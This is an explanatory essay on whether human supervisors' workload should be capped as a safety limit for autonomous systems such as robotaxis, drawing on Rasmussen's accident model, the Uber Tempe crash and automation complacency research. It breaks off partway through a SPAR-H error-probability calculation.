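# Human Supervisors' Workload as a Safety Constraint for Autonomous Systems

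## What supervisors of autonomous systems do, and what workload means

Robotaxis, drones, airliners on autopilot and nuclear power plants all run for long stretches under automatic control, and many such systems are safe only if a human supervisor notices trouble and steps in. A supervisor may look after one machine or several dozen, from the next room or another continent. Because people have limited attention and memory, a supervisor with too much to do misses things or responds late. Having almost nothing to do is also a problem, because long idle watching dulls attention and makes the supervisor slow to understand what has gone wrong.

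How much work one supervisor can handle is therefore a safety question as well as a staffing one. One safeguard is a workload limit, a level of work above which the operation must change or stop. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen made unacceptable workload one of the boundaries in his model of how accidents happen. Setting or judging a limit requires a few ideas from engineering and psychology, most of which predate robotaxis by decades.

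### Five jobs in one shift

Engineers call this work supervisory control, by analogy with managing people. A boss gives general directions, staff turn them into detailed actions, and the boss gets back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report on a workshop of nine specialists for the US National Research Council, draws this analogy and describes a cycle of five steps common to all such jobs. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. The steps repeat at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring take moments, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons reach the next plan only at long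 intervals.

A shift in remote assistance, where a person remotely advises a self-driving vehicle or approves its actions, contains all five. Much of what outsiders know about these shifts comes from letters that developers of self-driving vehicles sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Hours vary considerably. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, puts its supervisors on 12-hour day or night shifts, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger services, told Markey that a supervisor does just under seven hours of active work and takes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes.

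Planning starts before the shift, with staffing. Waymo, a robotaxi company, wrote to the senator that it tracks requests for help by city and time of day, alongside forecasts of trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough people on duty. During the shift, the supervisor plans only briefly, to work out what a stopped vehicle should do next. In the system that Motional described, a robotaxi stopped at a crowded pick-up area would send the supervisor an account of the situation and a proposed plan. The supervisor instructs the vehicle by approving the plan or suggesting another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round the blockage. The supervisor then monitors whether the vehicle carries out the plan, which it will do only if its own sensors find the way clear.

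If the vehicle stays stuck, the supervisor intervenes, and the methods vary by company. Motional may send staff to the vehicle. Tesla lets a supervisor take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour, while Aurora doesn't allow remote driving. Afterwards, May Mobility recreates poorly handled sessions as training simulations and reviews them with the supervisor involved.

Supervisors in this kind of work now do less monitoring. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person if the whole fleet is on the road, and nobody could watch 43 video feeds. Instead, a vehicle sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the supervisor then returns to a pool to await the next one. The six-part version of the cycle in Sheridan's *Interaction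 of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) fits this arrangement better, because it separates discovering that the automation has failed or finished from intervening. Waymo has moved most of the discovering into the vehicle and left the intervening to people.

Waymo designs its vehicles to be able to reject a supervisor's advice, but a short answer can still decide what a vehicle does. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The vehicle sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A supervisor in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus, according to the preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading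 Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash. The board did not report how busy the supervisor was, so the case is not evidence of overwork.

### Task demand, workload and utilisation

Task demand is the work a situation requires of the supervisor, such as answering ten requests an hour, and it is the same whoever is on duty. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the demand takes up. Ten requests an hour may leave an expert with plenty of spare capacity but badly strain a novice. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a NASA review (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017), adopts the view that workload arises from the task, the circumstances and the operator's skills together, so fog, a poor video link or a new recruit can each raise it even if the number of requests stays the same. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein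 and Abbass, 2018) lists experience, cognitive ability, skill and self-confidence as the personal factors, and notes that research on human-robot work has paid them much less attention than the other factors. Not everyone distinguishes the two terms. The NASA review itself at one point defines workload as a kind of task demand, so comparing limits from different sources requires checking whether each one caps task demand or workload.

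For robotaxis, even the demand on supervisors is undisclosed. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their supervisors step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Utilisation is the fraction of time a supervisor is busy with tasks. It equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average minutes each one takes, divided by 60. With invented numbers, if ten requests arrive each hour and an expert needs one minute for each, the expert's utilisation is 10/60, or about 17%. A novice who needs three minutes for each has a utilisation of 30/60, or 50%, under the same task demand. Utilisation suits mathematical models that treat the supervisor as a server working through a queue. Hussein and Abbass describe one such model, by Donmez and colleagues, for a person in charge of several unmanned vehicles. In it, the vehicles'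 level of autonomy is represented by the rate at which their tasks arrive, and the supervisor's workload affects how long each task takes. If a high workload slows the supervisor down, utilisation rises further even when the number of requests stays the same.

Utilisation is a useful but rough measure of workload. Waymo's supervisors do anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle, and an hour full of cabin checks could leave them more spare capacity than ten minutes handling a collision. Utilisation also leaves out what a person keeps in mind between tasks. This is one reason why researchers also use rating scales, on which people report how loaded they felt.

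Supervisors perform worse when their workload is too high (overload) or too low (underload). Overload typically impairs performance because the tasks need more capacity than the person has. Hussein and Abbass attribute the effect of underload to a drop in arousal, after which the person becomes more of an observer than a supervisor and much less able to correct a failure. Hooey and colleagues find general agreement that both conditions exist, but none on how to define objectively where either begins. They add that moving from one to the other may itself cause a temporary burst of workload, which is a problem for supervisors who spend most of their time waiting.

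Much of the damage comes from poor situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow, which are the three levels of a model by Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist. In the Austin case, a supervisor with full situation awareness would have seen the flashing lights and stop arms, understood that the bus was loading and traffic had to wait, and expected children near the road for some time. An overloaded supervisor may fail at the first level because there is more information than anyone could attend to. Remote supervisors have an added difficulty even on a quiet day, because each request opens on a scene they have not been following.

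### Why one total can hide an overloaded channel

The same amount of work can be much harder for a supervisor when the tasks interfere with each other. The psychologist Christopher Wickens explains this with multiple-resource theory, which holds that the mind has several partly separate pools of capacity and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. For example, watching a video while reading a message is harder than watching it while hearing the message, because reading and watching both need the eyes.

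Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, a 2008 review of the theory, distinguishes mental resources in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from acting, spatial material uses different resources from words, and sight uses different resources from hearing. Within sight, the sharp central vision used to read text differs from the wider vision used to sense movement and orientation. A simple model uses these distinctions to score how much two simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. Each task scores 0, 1 or 2 for difficulty, and the pair scores one more point for each distinction on which both tasks fall on the same side, giving a total from 0 to 8.

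In an invented example, a supervisor is following a difficult video scene (2 points) when an easy message comes in (1 point). If the message is text, the two tasks share perception, sight and central vision, though one is spatial and the other verbal. The sharing adds 3 points, for a total of 6. If the message is spoken, the tasks share only perception, and the total is 4. Both versions would count the same under a limit based only on the sum of the tasks' difficulty, which is 3 in each.

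In at least one driving simulator study, the model accounted for 98% of the variation between conditions in how much a second task impaired drivers' responses to sudden hazards, and 92% of the variation in performance on the second task itself. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others and partly because that version of the model left out the distinction between central and wider vision.

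Sounds can still interfere with visual tasks, because seeing and hearing share some general perceptual capacity. Two tasks that both involve language will also clash, whether the words are on a screen or in a headset. In *Auditory Preemption versus Multiple Resources*, by Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt, people steered a simulated vehicle while entering phone numbers, and they entered the numbers better when they heard them than when they saw them. But a sound can also draw attention away from where it is needed, which Wickens counts among the ways people divide their attention badly. The theory can be used to rank one arrangement of work against another, but not to show that either is acceptable. Wickens lists among its unsolved problems the lack of a single scale on which to draw a "red line" between spare capacity and overload.

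### What automation leaves for the supervisor

Better automation does not necessarily relieve people of these demands. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support.

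One task left to the human supervisor is monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A robotaxi's request for help is such an alarm. It spares the supervisor hours of watching empty streets, but a vehicle that misreads a scene with high confidence sends no request. Checking the machine's decisions is no easier than monitoring it. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the supervisor cannot verify its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

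The operator's other remaining task is to take over from the automation. Skills fade without use, and people are slow to recall the knowledge behind them if they rarely need it. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for this purpose. Someone who takes over from automation in a hurry has not had that time, and usually takes over because something is already wrong. The operator should then be more skilled and less loaded than average, but is likely to be neither. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

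*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and industrial experience, with no measurements of its own, and the studies it cites have mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that an autopilot improved control in a busy cockpit simulator, but that people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. In another experiment by Ephrath, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Automation seems to help most when the workload is already heavy. Three decades later, a review of subsequent research by Hooey and colleagues still listed the added work of managing automation and dealing with its surprises, along with a shift from physical to mental effort and long periods of underload.

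Bainbridge also observed that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy ones, and the robotaxi letters are loosely consistent with this. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote sessions involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles. After the vehicles got better at changing lanes and steering around things, the share fell to about 6%. Motional did not publish the number or difficulty of the remaining sessions. Waymo reports that its requests per mile have fallen materially and that its staffing will change accordingly, which presumably means more vehicles for each supervisor.

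For example, suppose a supervisor gets ten requests an hour, eight easy ones that take one minute each and two hard ones that take six minutes each. That is 20 minutes of work, a utilisation of 33%. New software then handles all the easy requests, leaving two an hour, so the company gives the supervisor five times as many vehicles. The supervisor again gets ten requests an hour, but all of them are hard, and they take the full 60 minutes. A limit of ten requests an hour would have permitted both arrangements.

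## Placing workload among the boundaries of safe operation

A company can be acting reasonably when it responds to better software by giving each supervisor more vehicles, since the vehicles do need less help and the supervisors may seem to be coping. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models how a series of such decisions can end in an accident. The model drew on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl had convinced Rasmussen that the organisations involved had moved toward the accident step by step under pressure to cut costs, and that the errors had not coincided by chance.

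### How ordinary work drifts toward accidents

Instructions never settle every detail of a job. A supervisor who must approve a robotaxi's manoeuvres still chooses how long to study the video, whether to check the view behind the vehicle, and which of two waiting vehicles to answer first. Rasmussen pictured all the workable ways of doing a job as a space in which people move around, looking for better ones. Three boundaries enclose the space. Past the economic boundary, the operation can't pay for itself. Past the workload boundary, the job takes more effort than people will accept. Past the safety boundary, which Rasmussen called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, accidents happen.

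Two steady pressures act inside this space. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure. Workers look for the easiest way to work, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Work also varies randomly because conditions differ from day to day and people try things out, a variation Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion. Suppose a supervisor skips the rear view on a busy evening, nothing goes wrong, and the queue gets shorter. Both steady pressures favour keeping the shortcut, and the only boundary in the direction they push is the safety boundary. Work will therefore very likely migrate toward that boundary, even if nobody intends to take more risk.

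People can't see exactly where the safety boundary lies, so they work to a perceived boundary that they hope falls short of the real one. The gap between the two is their margin for error. Safety campaigns can counter the drift toward the boundary, but in Rasmussen's view only for as long as the campaigns continue.

Several layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. If one defence lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so the lapse has no visible effect. The risk one person can safely take then depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen's map of the causes of the 1987 Zeebrügge ferry disaster includes excess truck loads, excess passengers, time pressure from operations managers and the crew's working patterns. Different departments made the decisions behind these causes at different times, and none could easily see how the decisions combined.

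### Why the workload boundary is not the safety boundary

In Rasmussen's model, the workload boundary marks how much work people will put up with, while accidents lie beyond a separate safety boundary. The workload boundary is easy to misread as the point where overloaded people start to make dangerous mistakes, a reading that would place a workload limit just inside it. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* adds that operations generally never reach the economic and workload boundaries, because people push away from both.

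Workload matters for safety because people reduce it by answering faster, checking less or leaving steps out. Rasmussen cites studies of nuclear power operators whose rule violations looked quite rational given their actual workload and time constraints. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, describe something similar at sea, where some companies save money by sailing without a third mate. The remaining seafarers work longer, rest less and take shortcuts, some of which they keep from the managers ashore.

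Suppose a supervisor receives 30 requests an hour and needs two minutes to examine each one properly. Utilisation is 100%, which nobody can keep up for a whole shift. If the supervisor starts to spend only one minute on each request, utilisation falls to 50%. A manager who watches only that figure would think the workload had become comfortable, although the supervisor is spending half as long as needed on each check. A 70% limit on utilisation would therefore rule out proper checking at this request rate but allow the rushed checks.

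The diagram leaves out the harm that overload does directly, without any shortcut, and it has no boundary for underload.

Someone therefore has to set a workload limit inside the safety boundary, and the diagram can't show where. Setting it requires a measure of workload, such as requests per hour or utilisation, and evidence of the level at which supervisors of that particular system begin to miss things or drop checks. The limit must be far enough below that level to allow for bad days and errors in the estimate. Someone must also have the duty and the means to act when workload reaches the limit, perhaps by pausing vehicles or calling in staff. Because supervisors can lower their workload by checking less, the limit must be paired with a measure of how thoroughly they check.

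### Where the gains from automation go

Rasmussen later worked with the physician Richard Cook to apply the model to hospitals. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) quote a "law of stretched systems", which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity". Whenever new technology improves a system, people stretch it to do more.

Cook and Rasmussen's version of the model adds a marginal boundary, which marks what an organisation treats as the limit of acceptable risk. Organisations usually pull this boundary back after a well-publicised accident, but it creeps outwards during long periods without one. Managers and staff test the boundary by working slightly beyond it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". Usually no accident follows, so the boundary looks too cautious and people move it outwards. Cook and Rasmussen expected this creep to offset some of the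 safety gains that hospitals hoped to get from information technology.

The same can happen when vehicles get better at driving themselves. Suppose each of 20 robotaxis asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, so their supervisor is busy for 40 minutes an hour, a utilisation of 67%. New software then halves the number of requests. With the same 20 vehicles, utilisation falls to 33%, which widens the safety margin. But the company could use the improvement to increase output instead, by assigning the supervisor 40 vehicles, and utilisation would return to 67%.

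In an ordinary hour, the supervisor with 40 vehicles is no busier than before. But if a network failure stops every vehicle at once, clearing the 40 requests takes 80 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for the old fleet of 20. The operation now copes worse with a surge than it did before the improvement, and the utilisation figure does not reflect this.

Taking part of the gain as output can be reasonable if supervisors had more margin than they needed. Rasmussen worried that people adapt to a wider margin without deciding to, as he thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Safety then depends on how easily they can recover from a mistake. A redesign that also makes the loss of control more sudden can leave the system less safe, even if it looks like an improvement.

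### From two people to one in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash, so avoiding the collision depended on the supervisor in the driver's seat.

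The supervisor was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads that evening looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.

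Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test vehicle. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including GM's Cruise, used two people. The tablet reduced the work of taking notes, and Uber used that reduction to put more vehicles on the road, much as the law of stretched systems would suggest.

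The NTSB criticised the change. It found that removing the second person increased the task demand on the one who remained, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed someone who could have spotted a hazard and whose presence would have reminded the supervisor of her duties, which increased the harm from Uber's weak oversight. But the board identified the probable cause as the supervisor's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight and its lack of measures against automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

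The supervisor's situation looks more like underload than overload, although the NTSB wrote of complacency and did not measure her workload. Her remaining task was to watch, alone, a system that usually needed no intervention, and nothing in the investigation suggests that she had too much to do. She said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and inexperience, and she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

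The case also resembles Rasmussen's account of how defences decay. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. It had cameras facing its supervisors but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had identified 18 people who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Each missing defence made safety depend more on the others, until it depended entirely on one person's attention. This resemblance does not prove Rasmussen's model, because one can nearly always find such a chain after an accident. The NTSB also did not establish that a second person would have prevented this accident.

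Several obvious limits would have allowed the arrangement, including a maximum of one vehicle per supervisor and a cap on requests per hour. After the crash, Uber made changes that addressed attention more directly. It put a second person back in each vehicle and gave that person all the note-taking, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that trigger an alert when the supervisor looks away from the road for several seconds.

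### When there is no slack left

The opposite failure occurs when work fills all the available capacity. Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", a term from nuclear power for a steam boiler that has filled completely with water. A boiler is manageable as long as it contains both water and steam, but when it goes solid, its behaviour changes suddenly and becomes hard to control.

They describe a large American hospital that ran with nearly every bed full for about five weeks. At one point, a surgical team had almost finished an operation but could not free the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by someone who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to pick them up.

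Hospital units usually have enough slack to absorb each other's delays. Without it, a small event in one unit can affect distant ones, and the whole operation can move much further toward the safety boundary in one step. Staff may respond by hiding remaining slack, for example by claiming that a free bed is still being cleaned. This protects their own unit but worsens the shortage for everyone else. Managers may tolerate the lack of slack because it spreads fixed costs over more patients. The hospital case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how much more likely accidents become.

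A pool of remote supervisors could go solid in a similar way. A difficult call occupies one supervisor, which barely affects the other vehicles while someone else is free but delays every vehicle in the queue once everyone is busy. A small increase in utilisation can therefore add much more delay when nearly all the supervisors are busy than when half of them are.

The engineer David Woods puts this loss of capacity at the centre of his theory. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines saturation as the point at which responding to current demands uses up a unit's capacity to respond to anything else. The risk of saturation depends on how much capacity remains compared with what present and upcoming events will require. A system that cannot control this risk is brittle, and its performance collapses quickly when events push it past its limits. In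 one form of collapse, called decompensation, problems multiply faster than people can respond to them.

Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation. A hypothetical supervisor who is busy for 36 minutes an hour has 24 minutes to spare. The worst event the company expects might add ten minutes of work on a calm night and 40 before a storm. Utilisation is 60% in both cases, but the supervisor has enough spare capacity only on the calm night. A workload limit based on the risk of saturation, rather than on utilisation, would require the company to add staff or withdraw vehicles before the storm arrives, while the supervisor still looks comfortable.

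Surfing Complexity explains that Rasmussen's model has a single boundary at which accidents happen, whereas Woods's has an envelope with several boundaries, and crossing any of them can cause an accident. Pressure for efficiency moves work toward the edge in Rasmussen's model, but makes performance at the edge more brittle in Woods's. A limit on workload alone suits Woods's problem better than Rasmussen's, because it can preserve spare capacity but can't show whether supervisors created that capacity by dropping checks.

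Woods also warns that organisations tend to be overconfident about where their boundaries lie. One reason is that capable staff anticipate bottlenecks and fill the gaps themselves. Their managers then see a system that works and may cut the resources it depends on.

### A model without units or dates

Someone who has to set a numerical limit may object that Rasmussen's diagram has no units for measuring the distance to the safety boundary and doesn't predict when a system will reach it. Cook and Rasmussen concede much of this. They call the model descriptive and write that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the boundary is.

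Simulations have shown that the account is at least coherent. In 2021 Morrison and Wears simulated the model on a computer as a set of feedback loops. As Nizar and colleagues describe it, pressures for safety and efficiency move a simulated organisation along a single scale from less safe to safer. When the organisation crosses its marginal boundary without an accident, it accepts a lower boundary, which weakens the pressure to be safe. Success at the lower level also raises the efficiency that managers expect, so the two loops reinforce each other. The simulations reproduced the drift that Rasmussen described, including organisations that kept operating around the margin until they were running a very high risk of catastrophe. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the match is not independent evidence for Rasmussen's theory, because the model's structure came from it.

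The 2021 model also merged workload and efficiency into one boundary, so it can't show the effect of workload alone. Nizar and colleagues separated them again for ship crews. In their model, efficiency pressure raises the crew's workload, and the crew responds with shortcuts that bring the ship closer to an accident. They compared managers who knew about only some of the shortcuts with managers who knew the real situation on board, and ran each version 100 times. Over ten simulated years, accidents averaged 8.56 with partly informed managers and 4.99 with fully informed ones, a reduction of 42%. Over one year, the reduction was 35%.

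These percentages should not go into a safety case. The variables have no units and were not fitted to data from real ships. In the model, fully informed managers use what they know when they balance safety against efficiency, but real managers might learn of the shortcuts and do nothing. The more useful result is that a workload problem can stay hidden because the crew is managing it.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, raises the objection about units and tries to answer it for computer systems. When a request from one program to another fails, the program may try again, which can rescue the request but adds work. Krasnovsky measured retries as a share of all attempts and set a limit of 50%. In two test runs, the share was 16.67%, or 20 retries out of 120 attempts. It had just risen to that level in one run and fallen to it in the other,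 so the same reading occurred in a system moving toward the limit and in one moving away from it. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20%, the calculated distance to it shrank from 1.394 to 0.193, although the system's behaviour had not changed.

Both distinctions would help with human supervisors. A utilisation of 60% means something different after a month of steady increases than after a month of decreases, and a record of past limits shows whether a team has moved closer to its limit or managers have moved the limit. But using Krasnovsky's distances to forecast when a system will reach a limit would require knowing how fast it will move and whether it will keep going in the same direction. Krasnovsky also has not yet shown that crossing these limits leads to failures, and the measurements do not include organisational pressures, which drive Rasmussen's model.

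Rasmussen proposed identifying the boundaries of safe operation, making them visible to the people doing the work, and letting those people practise coping with them. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than requiring a very large margin, because pressure would erode that margin unpredictably. For remote supervisors, this could mean displaying how long the oldest request has waited and how many supervisors are free, and using a simulator to rehearse surges in requests until supervisors recognise the point at which they start to skip checks.

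The remedy depends on good measurement. Rasmussen treated safety as a problem of feedback control and warned that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." If a company displays only utilisation, its supervisors and managers will rely on a measure that improves when people stop checking. Managers can also turn a visible limit into a staffing target, adding vehicles until every supervisor is just below it. That is defensible only if the limit is based on good evidence and does not change when demand rises. Cook and Rasmussen associate relatively fixed margins, and deliberately small movements around them, with high-reliability organisations. Their examples are US commercial aviation and nuclear power, both closely regulated.

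## Deciding whether workload needs a safety limit

Rasmussen's model explains how pressure can wear away a safety margin, but it doesn't establish that any particular operation needs a workload limit. A limit costs money, because it means more staff or fewer vehicles, so anyone who proposes one needs an argument. The usual argument starts from the safety case, the documented reasoning by which a company shows that its system is safe enough to operate:

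1. The safety case relies on a person to intervene when the automation fails.
2. The chance that the person intervenes correctly and in time depends on workload.
3. Workload depends on how the company designs and staffs the system.
4. Therefore the company must either keep workload within bounds or stop relying on the intervention.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support, because a company could instead show that its supervisors intervene reliably at every workload the operation can produce. For example, someone in the driver's seat of one vehicle will never face 40 requests at once. That arrangement already limits the workload, so a formal limit would add little. The argument applies where workload can reach levels at which nobody has shown that people perform well.

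### Whether safety depends on the intervention

The test of the first premise is what happens if the supervisor answers late, wrongly or not at all. In the Tempe crash, safety depended on the person in the driver's seat. By contrast, when a robotaxi stops and asks for advice, a late answer leaves it where it is, which is usually a nuisance and occasionally a danger, as on a level crossing. A wrong answer can matter more, as it did with the school bus in Austin. One job can therefore include some tasks that safety depends on and others that it doesn't. The argument covers only the first kind, whether or not the supervisor is called an adviser.

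A company that relies on a person also has to show that the person can do what the safety case assumes. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) says the person needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to intervene. Understanding and intervening both take time. The paper cites research on automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) says people may need up to 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis in industrial operations.

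These figures are rough and will vary with the task, but they are enough to reject some safety cases. If a situation allows only a few seconds to respond, as in Tempe, a safety case can't rely on a supervisor who is busy with something else, even if their average utilisation over the shift is low.

### What people lose when the automation does more

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from experiments in which people work with automation that later breaks down. Jamieson and Skraaning, human factors researchers, discuss the main attempt to pool these results, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of a given step or took over later steps in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

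Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 when the rankings are opposite to +1 when they are the same.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
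| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it broke down. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, while the other three results were significant. The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared designs on either side of that boundary, crossing it had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six tested people after a breakdown, so the boundary is only a plausible place for trouble.

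These results support the second premise less directly than they seem to. In five experiments, people with more automation did worse at the task by hand after the automation failed. Rated workload fell in two of the experiments and showed no consistent change in the other three, so the participants did not do worse because they had too much to do. A workload cap that allowed the less automated designs would also have allowed the more automated ones.

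One of the three was a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from coded rules. Some participants kept more of the decision for themselves than others. When the system failed, those who had left the decisions to it had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide. The experimenters thought the most likely cause was that these people had switched from working out the problem to watching the system's solution. This could not be seen in the participants' workload ratings, because they did not feel noticeably less loaded.

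Recent driving research shows a similar gap between workload and attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. All compared manual driving with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Workload did not differ significantly, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities, such as using a phone, when the automation was on.

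The average combines some conflicting results. Some studies found that partial automation lowered workload, while one by Kim and colleagues found that it raised workload, which they attributed to the effort of supervising for a long time. The studies also measured workload in different ways, from questionnaires to heart rate and reaction tests, and these measures often give different results. Even so, a company could not infer from normal workload readings that its supervisors were watching the road.

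### Competing tasks and empty hours

Research on complacency comes closer to testing the second premise, because some experiments varied the amount of other work without changing the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a typical experiment, participants in a simplified cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught nearly all of the automation's failures when checking the gauges was their only task, but missed many when they also had to steer and manage fuel, especially if the automation had been consistently reliable until then.

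Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This matters for setting a limit because a supervisor can look competent on every visible task while neglecting to check the automation. Measuring how quickly the supervisor clears requests would not reveal this neglect.

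Having too little to do can also slow people's reactions. In *Back to the future*, Young and Stanton (2007) measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked in a simulator under two levels of automation. They reported a "striking increase in reaction times" compared with earlier results for manual driving. Later researchers put the increase at 1 to 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 21 metres. The manual figures came from other experiments, so differences in equipment or hazards may explain part of the increase.

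The two researchers had already proposed an explanation, which they called malleable attentional resources theory. It holds that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a light task and doesn't recover at once when the task becomes heavy. If that is right, a supervisor with a utilisation of 10% does not have the other 90% in reserve, and calculations of spare capacity will be too optimistic on quiet nights. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe capacity directly, and a bored driver who brakes late may have chosen to pay less attention rather than lost capacity.

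The second premise therefore needs amending. Performance depends on workload, since competing tasks can make people miss failures they would otherwise catch, but it also depends on how involved people remain in the decisions. A workload ceiling addresses the first problem but not a decline in involvement, which can happen while workload stays the same.

The third premise is also only partly true. A company decides how many vehicles each supervisor has and which situations trigger a request, but it can't control everything that affects workload. It also can't assume that more automation will reduce workload. The 2014 meta-analysis included 12 experiments that recorded people's own ratings of their workload. As automation increased, workload fell in six of them, rose strongly in two and showed no relation in four. These uncertainties are a reason to measure workload in each new design and to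 leave a margin below any limit. They don't weaken the case for having a limit, because the company still controls most of the demand.

### Turning workload into an error probability

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have quantified the second premise for decades. In human reliability analysis, they estimate the probability that people will fail at a task and enter it in a risk model alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. A widely used method is SPAR-H, developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts following the NRC's step-by-step guidance classify the task as diagnosis, action or both, rate the factors that affect performance, and calculate an error probability. They then adjust that probability for any connection with earlier errors and check it against a minimum.

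The starting values are 0.01 for diagnosis, or one error in 100 attempts, and 0.001 for action. Analysts multiply these by a number for each of eight factors. In the 2005 manual, high stress has a multiplier of 2 and extreme stress 5, while a moderately complex task has a multiplier of 2 and a highly complex one 5. For a highly complex diagnosis under high stress, the calculation is:

0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10

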